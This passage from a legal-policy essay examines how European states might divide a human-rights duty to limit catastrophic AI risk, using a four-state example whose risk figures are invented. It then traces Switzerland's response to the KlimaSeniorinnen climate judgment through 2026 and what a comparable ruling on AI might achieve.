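Another rule would assign the duty to the states that control developers, chips or data centres, because they are able to act, although control does not settle who should pay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counted about 500 large AI computing systems up to March 2025. The United States hosted about 75 per cent of their computing power and China about 15 per cent, while the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had small shares. The exact shares are uncertain, because the count covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's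 capacity and companies have built much more since. Most leading developers are also American or Chinese. Europe has more control over chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

A rule based on benefit would require more of states that gain from AI through tax revenue, cheaper services or better medicine. That seems fair, but most of the benefits are still to come and governments would dispute their size. A levy on AI sales in each country would be a crude way to apply the rule, but officials can at least count sales.

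### Sharing a 1 per cent ceiling among four states

Suppose that governments agreed to keep the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent per decade, and that the world consisted of four states. States A and B resemble the United States and China, in round figures. State C is a European country with one developer, and state D represents all other countries. Without regulation, the probability would be 5 per cent per decade, and each state would contribute to it in proportion to the computing power it hosts. The figures for C and D and all the risk figures are invented.

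| State | Population | Computing power | Risk without rules | Allowance by population | Allowance by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 75% | 3.75% | 0.05% | 0.75% |
| B | 20% | 15% | 0.75% | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| C | 1% | 2% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| D | 74% | 8% | 0.40% | 0.74% | 0.08% |
| World | 100% | 100% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

If the states divided the ceiling by population, A would have to cut its risk by nearly 99 per cent, while D could almost double its own. If A had six developers, each would have to keep its risk below roughly one in 120,000 a year, and no existing method could show that it had.

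If the states divided the ceiling by computing power, each would have to make the same four-fifths cut in its risk. A would keep three quarters of the world's permitted risk because it already causes three quarters of the current risk. This is grandfathering, which the EU's advisers rejected for emissions.

The states could instead divide the 4-percentage-point reduction. Under a population rule, D would have to remove 2.96 points, although its own developers cause only 0.40. It could do so only by lowering the risk in A, where it has no authority. The same problem arises for every European state that fears a catastrophe starting abroad.

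### Why shares of risk cannot be traded like tonnes

A country that emits less than its carbon allowance can sell the difference to one that emits more. Under the population rule, D has 0.34 points to spare and could sell them to A, whose allowance would rise from 0.05 to 0.39. On paper, the world total would stay at 1 per cent.

Officials can check an emissions trade by comparing a country's emissions inventory with its permits, but nobody could check this trade, because a decade without a catastrophe would not show whether A's real risk had been 0.39 or 3.75. Each government would also have a reason to accept a low estimate of its own risk, since A would need to buy less and D would have more to sell.

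It is also unclear which state the risk should be attributed to. A company based in A might train a model in a data centre in D, and a terrorist group in C might use it to make a pathogen. Each government could say that the danger arose mainly in one of the other two. Carbon dioxide emissions are easier to attribute because they are released in a known country.

A state also cannot repay an overshoot. When a climate rule gives Switzerland a negative budget, it can pay for emission cuts abroad or for removing carbon from the air, but no payment could undo a catastrophe. Selling an allowance would also endanger the seller's own people, because D has 74 per cent of the world's population and would suffer most of the deaths. A European government that sold its allowance would be accepting money to expose its residents to more danger, which is hard to reconcile with its duty to protect them under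 Article 8.

### Dividing tasks instead

States could divide the protective tasks rather than the risk, with each state taking on those that its territory, industry and expertise allow it to perform.

| What the state has | Example | Its task |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United Kingdom, France | License and test models, and make developers protect the weights |
| Essential equipment | Netherlands | Control exports and track where the machines go |
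| Large data centres | Any host state | Know who is running large training runs, and practise emergency shutdowns |
| Money and specialists | Switzerland, Germany | Fund independent testing and research on verifying agreements |
| Users of AI | Every state | Set conditions for selling models, and collect incident reports |
| Hospitals, networks and DNA suppliers | Every state | Prepare for attacks and epidemics |

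A court can check whether a state has done its task, for instance by looking at whether inspectors visited a laboratory and what they did about their findings. States also do not have to agree first on how likely a catastrophe is. The state with control would act, but the costs could be divided by ability to pay, much as they are in the United Nations regular budget. A poor country with a large data centre might therefore inspect it with money from richer ones.

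The main weakness of dividing the duty into tasks is that every state could complete its list while the worldwide risk remained far too high. A government might also choose the easiest tasks and call them its share. The EU's climate advisers offer a partial answer to this second problem. A state could do as much as is feasible at home and then help elsewhere, without waiting for agreement on a formula. Judges could ask what a government had failed to do that was within its power, and compare it with states in a similar position. But they could not tell whether all states' efforts together were enough without a joint assessment, perhaps from the experts behind the International AI Safety Report.

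### Models trained abroad and used at home

Most Europeans who use frontier AI use models from American companies. In the Swiss case, the Court faced a similar question about embedded emissions, which foreign factories release when they make goods that Swiss households import. By one estimate, these made up 70 per cent of Switzerland's greenhouse gas footprint in 2015. The government argued that the emissions fell outside its jurisdiction because it had no direct control over their sources.

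In paragraph 287 the Court saw no real problem of jurisdiction, because the women lived in Switzerland. In paragraph 283 it left open whether Switzerland was responsible for the effects of emissions embedded in imports, and it never decided the question because it found a breach on other grounds. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz nevertheless tells the Committee of Ministers that Swiss rules must cover these emissions. It relies on paragraph 280, where the Court said that discussing Switzerland's responsibility without them would be difficult, if not impossible, but that passage concerned the scope of the complaint.

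A Lisbon resident who complained about Portugal's handling of an American model would also be within Portugal's jurisdiction, because she lives there. Portugal's responsibility would depend on where the danger arises. If someone in Lisbon used the model to make a pathogen, Portugal would be like any state that allows a dangerous product onto its market. It could set conditions for the sale of such models and punish misuse. This case is easier than that of embedded emissions, where the harm comes from making the goods rather than using them.

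If developers lost control of a model during training in California, the comparison with embedded emissions would be closer. Portuguese customers pay for a tiny part of the training, and Portugal cannot inspect the data centre. But it can help decide, through the EU, what evidence of safe training a company must provide before selling in the EU. Under the real-prospect test, Portugal's responsibility would depend on whether such conditions could change the company's behaviour. Portugal alone probably could not achieve that, but the EU might. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no seller to regulate, and Portugal would have to rely mainly on adaptation.

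Dividing risk among states would be difficult with this overlap. If the model counted against both the American and the Portuguese allowances, the same danger would appear twice in the world total. If it counted against only one, the other state would have less reason to act. Neither problem arises when two regulators test the same model.

### The missing treaty

A government could object that differentiated shares come from a treaty and that AI has no equivalent. In paragraph 442 the Court reasoned from the climate treaties that it "follows, therefore" that each state has its own share. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI imposes the same general duties on every party. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to differentiation, because it gives a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to "actors" developing the most powerful systems, but these are mainly companies.

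The objection is convincing against assigning each state a numerical share. Judges would have to invent both the total and the rule for dividing it, and in KlimaSeniorinnen they declined to choose a rule even with a treaty to guide them.

The objection is much weaker against a division of tasks, because the Court's older case law already requires more of a state that can do more to reduce a threat. Spain's duty in *López Ostra* did not depend on a treaty about tannery waste. A claimant could argue, without mentioning common but differentiated responsibilities, that the United Kingdom must supervise Google DeepMind because it is the state with the power to do so.

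The German Federal Constitutional Court adds a reason for acting before there is an agreement. It held that the state must seek international solutions to climate change, carry out those it agrees to, and take national action even if no agreement is possible. Because a state depends on others to solve the problem, it must avoid giving them incentives to undermine cooperation, and its own measures should strengthen their confidence that the goal is achievable. This argument about trust is no weaker for AI, although a government sued over AI would point out that the duty comes from Article 20a of the German constitution, which protects the natural foundations of life, and that the court took its temperature limit from the Paris Agreement. A European government could open its own laboratories and data centres to inspection without waiting for a treaty. Doing so would give other countries a reason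 to consider the same step.

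## What the judgment has changed in Switzerland

If the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state owed its residents better protection from AI, the claimant would still depend on that state to provide it. Switzerland is so far the only state that has had to respond to losing a case under the climate standard. The Swiss case was still open in December 2026, two years and eight months after the judgment.

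### How a judgment takes effect

Under Article 46 of the Convention, a state must comply with a judgment against it, and the Committee of Ministers supervises how it does so. In paragraphs 655 to 657 of KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court explained that its judgments are essentially declaratory. They establish that a state has breached the Convention, and the state chooses how to remedy the breach, provided its measures are consistent with the Court's conclusions. The Court sometimes names a measure, as it did later when it gave Italy two years to adopt a strategy on toxic waste. It did not do so for Switzerland, because the issues were complex and states have some freedom in this field. It considered Switzerland, with the Committee's help, "better placed than the Court to assess the specific measures".

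Supervision works mostly through documents. *Watch this space, Take 2*, a post by the legal scholar Başak Çali on the blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that the losing government must file either an action plan, which sets out what it will do, or an action report, which describes what it has done and signals that it wants the case closed. The winning side, campaign groups and national human rights institutions can reply. Diplomats from the 46 member states then adopt a decision.

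If the Committee is satisfied, it closes the case with a final resolution. In more difficult cases it can adopt an interim resolution. At its June 2026 meeting it adopted only one, alongside 42 ordinary decisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026). By a two-thirds majority it can also ask the Court to rule that a state is refusing to comply, as it did against Azerbaijan in 2017 and Turkey in 2022, in cases about imprisoned government critics. The Committee cannot fine a government or change its laws. Switzerland has so far received only ordinary decisions.

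### Switzerland's response in 2024

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations criticising the judgment. The National Council called applying the Convention to environmental matters an "illegitimate and inappropriate means of judicial activism" (International IDEA's translation). The chambers asked the government to tell the Committee that Switzerland saw no reason to do more.

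The government reached much the same conclusion in more polite terms. On 28 August it confirmed its commitment to the Convention, criticised the Court's broad reading of it, and said that Swiss policy already met the judgment's climate requirements. It paid the association's costs on time but opposed giving associations a wider right to sue over the climate.

In early October, six months after losing the case, the government filed an action report, which meant that it considered it had done what the judgment required. It relied on two laws due to take effect on 1 January 2025, the revised CO2 Act and a law on renewable electricity. The CO2 Act commits Switzerland to cutting emissions to half their 1990 level by 2030 and allows it to make up any shortfall with reductions abroad.

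The government again objected that there are too many methods of calculating a carbon budget, an argument the Court had already rejected. It added that Switzerland had argued for fixed national targets in the Paris Agreement negotiations, but that other states had not accepted them. It did agree that its targets must help keep warming within 1.5°C.

The women's association, three groups of campaign organisations and the Swiss human rights institution all urged the Committee to reject the report. One group, led by Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network, objected that Switzerland had simply added up the emissions its existing targets would allow. The group called the result "a declaration of intent to emit", regardless of how much of the global budget remained.

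### The Committee's decisions of 2025

On 6 March 2025 the Committee welcomed the new Swiss laws but kept the case open. It asked the authorities to "further demonstrate" that their framework meets the Court's requirements and "relies on a quantification, through a carbon budget or otherwise" of national emission limits. The last phrase repeats the Court's wording in paragraph 570. Greenpeace presented the decision as a victory, and Çali called it a landmark.

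In a comment under Çali's post, Pranav Ganesan read it more cautiously. He compared the Committee to a teacher who rejects a pupil's answer for not showing the working. The Committee had not found Swiss emissions too high, and the words "or otherwise" let Switzerland keep its figure and explain it better. The government did so in June, sending a more detailed explanation.

The Committee's second decision, of 17 September 2025, disappointed the applicants. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* complains that, instead of enforcing the central requirement, the Committee invited Switzerland to set up a body to monitor its own progress. The organisations feared that politicians were watering down the judgment.

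KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's later *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) supports only part of that complaint. According to its summary, the Committee strongly welcomed the new targets for 2025 to 2030 and stressed that Switzerland must also carry them out. The Committee said the issues around a carbon budget were too complex for it to settle how to calculate one. By this account, it did not approve the Swiss figure or rule that Switzerland could do without a budget. But it had made quantification the main issue in March, and by September it was no longer pressing the point. The summary does not separate the decision from background notes by the Council's secretariat, so some of the explanation may come from officials and not from the governments that voted.

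The Committee instead invited Switzerland only to "consider the opportunity" of establishing an independent body to check progress towards the climate targets and recommend remedies when the country fell behind. Several other European countries already have one. The British committee has advised governments since 2008 and has eight scientific members and about 40 staff, according to Blick's *Bekommt die Schweiz Klima-Kontrolleure?*. The German one only gives scientific assessments. Even Greenpeace's climate expert, Georg Klingler, did not want the Swiss body to have the power to impose sanctions. Mike Egger, a member of parliament for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, dismissed the proposed body as a "self-help group" for the left and the Greens.

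### Missed targets and a refused climate council

Six weeks after the September decision, the government's climate chief, Reto Burkard of the Federal Office for the Environment, cast doubt on the target the Committee had just welcomed. He told a conference in Bern on 30 October 2025 that "we will miss our 2030 climate targets – and massively so". The association gave the Committee a translation of a newspaper report of his remarks.

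Much of the shortfall is in reductions abroad. Switzerland planned to obtain a third of its cuts, 34 million tonnes, by paying for projects in other countries. By the autumn of 2025 it had certificates for 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04 per cent of that amount, from one project in Thailand and one in Ghana. Burkard hoped the number would triple or quadruple by the end of the year, which would still have been less than 0.2 per cent. He thought the government could close the gap only by spending about 400 million francs a year, and that there was too little time even for that.

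Burkard blamed parliament, which had chosen the measures after his office warned that the domestic ones would not be enough. He wanted no more targets, only measures that voters would tolerate and parliament would pass. In its February 2026 filing, the association added that the government had cut funding for building renovation and that transport emissions had fallen by only 7 per cent since 1990.

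On 30 September 2026 the government told the Committee that it would not set up an independent climate council. According to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the government proposed instead that ProClim, a network of climate scientists, should meet regularly with it and the environment minister. It would also consider more precise rules on internal monitoring for the period after 2030. Cordelia Bähr, the association's lead lawyer, replied that a council is meant to review policy continuously and independently, which is different from supplying more knowledge.

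*Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a "pattern of resistance" that began with the Court's judgment. The pattern is real, but the Committee had asked Switzerland only to consider a council, so Switzerland did not break an order by considering the idea and declining it.

The Committee published its third decision on 4 December 2026. It found a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked the authorities to report on the state of the legislation and any improvements, according to an agency report in Südostschweiz, *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. It welcomed an outside expert report that Switzerland had obtained on how to review its climate policy, but wanted to know what concrete steps would make the monitoring effective. The Committee will examine the case again by December 2027, according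 to Blick's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026).

### What was already under way before April 2024

Switzerland presented the revised CO2 Act as its main response to the judgment, but parliament passed the act before anyone outside the Court knew the result. The judges adopted the judgment on 14 February 2024 and published it on 9 April. Parliament passed the act on 15 March, filling the legislative gap for 2025 to 2030. Legislators knew the case was pending, which may have influenced them, but Switzerland needed a new law anyway because its previous targets ran out in 2024.

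| Measure | Date | Likely effect of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Act, with targets for 2040 and 2050 | Voters approved it in June 2023 | None |
| Law on renewable electricity | Parliament passed it in September 2023; voters approved it in June 2024 | None on the text |
| Revised CO2 Act, with the 2030 target | Parliament passed it on 15 March 2024 | None or slight |
| Pledge to cut emissions by at least 65 per cent by 2035 | January 2025 | Slight: states had to submit new pledges under the Paris Agreement |
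| Revised CO2 Ordinance | April 2025 | Slight: the Act needed detailed rules |
| Explanations of the planned emissions figure | February and June 2025 | Strong: the government wrote them for the Committee |
| Expert report and regular meetings with ProClim | 2026 | Strong: they answer the Committee's invitation |
| Adaptation plan for 2026 to 2031 | October 2026 | Slight: it renews an older strategy after a very hot summer |

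The two rows marked "strong" contain no measure that reduces emissions directly. The Committee could still count the CO2 Act in Switzerland's favour, because its job is to check whether the breach has ended, whatever the cause. A state may therefore comply with a judgment even if the judgment did not change its policy.

The adaptation plan shows how other pressures can produce the same kind of result. It contains 56 measures, and the government based it on a 2025 analysis of climate risks, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat verabschiedet Strategie gegen Hitze und Trockenheit*. Four party groups had demanded an urgent debate on heat in the National Council, where the environment minister promised the plan for the autumn, as Cash's *Nationalrat nimmt Rösti zum Thema Hitze in die Zange* reports. The Green Party found the plan timid, and its press release *Klimakrise* (Wüstholz, 2026) calls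 it a sticking-plaster policy that avoids a timetable for giving up fossil fuels.

### Whether Switzerland now has a carbon budget

The Swiss government expects emissions of 660 million tonnes from 2020 to 2050 under its existing targets. The association objects that this total shows how much of the global budget Switzerland "intends to claim, rather than how much it is entitled to". Because the total is based on the existing targets, it cannot show that they are too weak. Switzerland still lacks the kind of budget the applicants want, which would start from the global limit, give the country a fair share, and perhaps force the government to tighten its targets.

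Under the judgment, the dispute is about whether such a total counts as "another equivalent method of quantification". Ganesan thinks it might, because the Court faulted Switzerland for not attempting to quantify and never decided how much weight a fair share should carry. But paragraph 550(a) requires the figures to be in line with the global climate goal. To meet that condition, the government would have to show that 660 million tonnes is compatible with 1.5°C, and the Committee has declined to say how to test this.

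The applicants therefore have a figure they can challenge, which they lacked before the judgment. In February 2025, the Swiss government had to send the Committee corrections to its estimate of how much of the remaining global budget the country would use. This made the government more open about its estimate, but the targets did not change.

### What courts have done with the ruling

The judgment also found that the Swiss courts had not taken the association's case seriously, and there is little evidence yet that the courts have changed. The association's table of progress lists only one relevant decision, from 17 December 2025, when the cantonal court of Zug agreed to hear a claim by residents of the Indonesian island of Pari against the Swiss cement company Holcim, whose emissions they blame for flooding.

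The decision makes room for climate claims, but it does not show that the Swiss courts have corrected the fault the European Court of Human Rights found. The Pari claim is a private lawsuit against a company, whereas the women wanted a court to review their own government's inaction. No Swiss court has yet examined whether the country's climate policy is adequate. Because the government opposes wider rights for associations, it is left to judges to allow such cases.

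Courts elsewhere in Europe have made more use of the ruling, with mixed results. Sweden's Supreme Court rejected a climate case by a group of young people in February 2025, but indicated that an association meeting certain conditions could bring one, which closely follows the Strasbourg approach. In the Netherlands, the Hague Court of Appeal cited the judgment in November 2024 when it accepted that Shell must help prevent dangerous climate change, but it refused to order the company to cut its emissions by a set percentage.

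In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague found that the Netherlands had not adequately protected the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change, and ordered the state to write binding emission targets into law. The High Court in London considered the Swiss ruling in October 2024 but still dismissed a challenge to the British government's climate adaptation programme. National judges can therefore use the ruling to order action more directly than Strasbourg did, but the ruling does not compel them to.

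### Slow pressure or paperwork

Those who believe the ruling is working can point out that Switzerland wanted the case closed in October 2024 and has failed three times to achieve this. Each examination has forced the government to publish information, such as its emissions total or its reasons for refusing a council. Its explanations have also given opponents material to use against it. When Burkard spoke at the conference, the association could put his forecast before 46 governments, and a year later the Committee found that the 2030 target was at risk. The Committee has also moved from asking whether Switzerland has a target to the question that matters more for the climate, which is how Switzerland will meet it.

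The case for the other reading is stronger at present. The judgment has not produced any Swiss law with a measurable effect on emissions. The government still has not calculated its fair share and has rejected the one institution the Committee suggested. It is likely to miss its main climate target, as it did in 2020. Strasbourg has obtained mostly documents, and the governments on the Committee have a reason to be lenient because each would have to meet the same demands at home. A government with no carbon budget, for example, will hesitate to insist that Switzerland adopt one.

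The association and Greenpeace want more pressure on Switzerland, so they have reason to describe its record as a failure, while the government wants the case closed. Burkard's forecast and the Committee's December finding deserve more weight, the first because it embarrassed his own employer and the second because the Committee is not a party to the case. Both support the view that the formal gap has closed but the emissions problem remains.

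The law for 2031 to 2040 will be a better test of the judgment's effect because, unlike the CO2 Act, it will have been debated after the judgment. The government planned to publish a draft for consultation by June 2026. If the law contains a calculated budget or an independent monitor that Switzerland would otherwise have refused, the case that the judgment exerts slow but real pressure will be much stronger.

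### What a similar ruling on AI could produce

Suppose the Court found that the United Kingdom had breached Article 8 because no authority could stop the release of a dangerous AI model. If the government reacted as Switzerland did, it would point to a law already before Parliament, perhaps an amended cybersecurity bill, and ask the Committee to close the case. The Committee would probably welcome the new power and then ask whether the regulator had ever used it. That question would matter because the power would protect people only if the regulator was prepared to use it.

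The Committee would be much less likely to ask for a numerical ceiling on AI risk than for an independent body to examine the government's claims. It considered itself unable to settle how to calculate a national carbon budget, even though the IPCC had estimated the global one and experts had worked out several Swiss shares, and it has nothing comparable to start from on AI. In Britain, a request for an independent body would mean giving the existing AI Security Institute legal powers, which should be easier than creating a new body. But a government can decline such an invitation, and when Switzerland did, the Committee's next decision only asked further questions.

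Parts of a judgment on AI might be easier to carry out than the Swiss one. A duty to test models before release would bind a few companies rather than most households, and the Committee could ask within a year whether inspections had taken place. But Parliament could still agree to a safety aim and then refuse the money or powers needed to achieve it, which is the obstacle Burkard described.

The Swiss timetable is discouraging for claims about a technology that changes within months. The women waited more than seven years for their judgment. The Committee examined the case 11, 17 and 32 months after the judgment, and may not examine it again until the 44th month. By then, more than eleven years will have passed since the women's first request to the Swiss authorities. A claimant should therefore ask for rules that stay useful when the models change, such as a standing power to inspect, rather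 than limits on a particular system that will be obsolete before the Committee first examines the case. A national court that could apply the ruling itself, as the court in The Hague did for Bonaire, might save several years.

None of this establishes how well such rulings work in general, because we cannot know whether Switzerland would have written the same laws if it had won the case. *Urgenda* presents the same difficulty. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered a 25 per cent cut in emissions by 2020, and the Netherlands narrowly achieved it. The country had closed a coal-fired power station early to help, but the pandemic also cut emissions that year.

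Switzerland is also an unusual country to generalise from. Its governments normally respect court judgments, so resistance there is a bad sign for compliance elsewhere. But Swiss voters can overturn climate laws by referendum, which makes policy harder to change than in a country where a parliamentary majority is enough. A ruling may also have most of its effect on governments that never appear in court, because their lawyers warn them that they could be sued next. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare many states over several years, including some that have not been sued, and for AI they would have no cases to compare.
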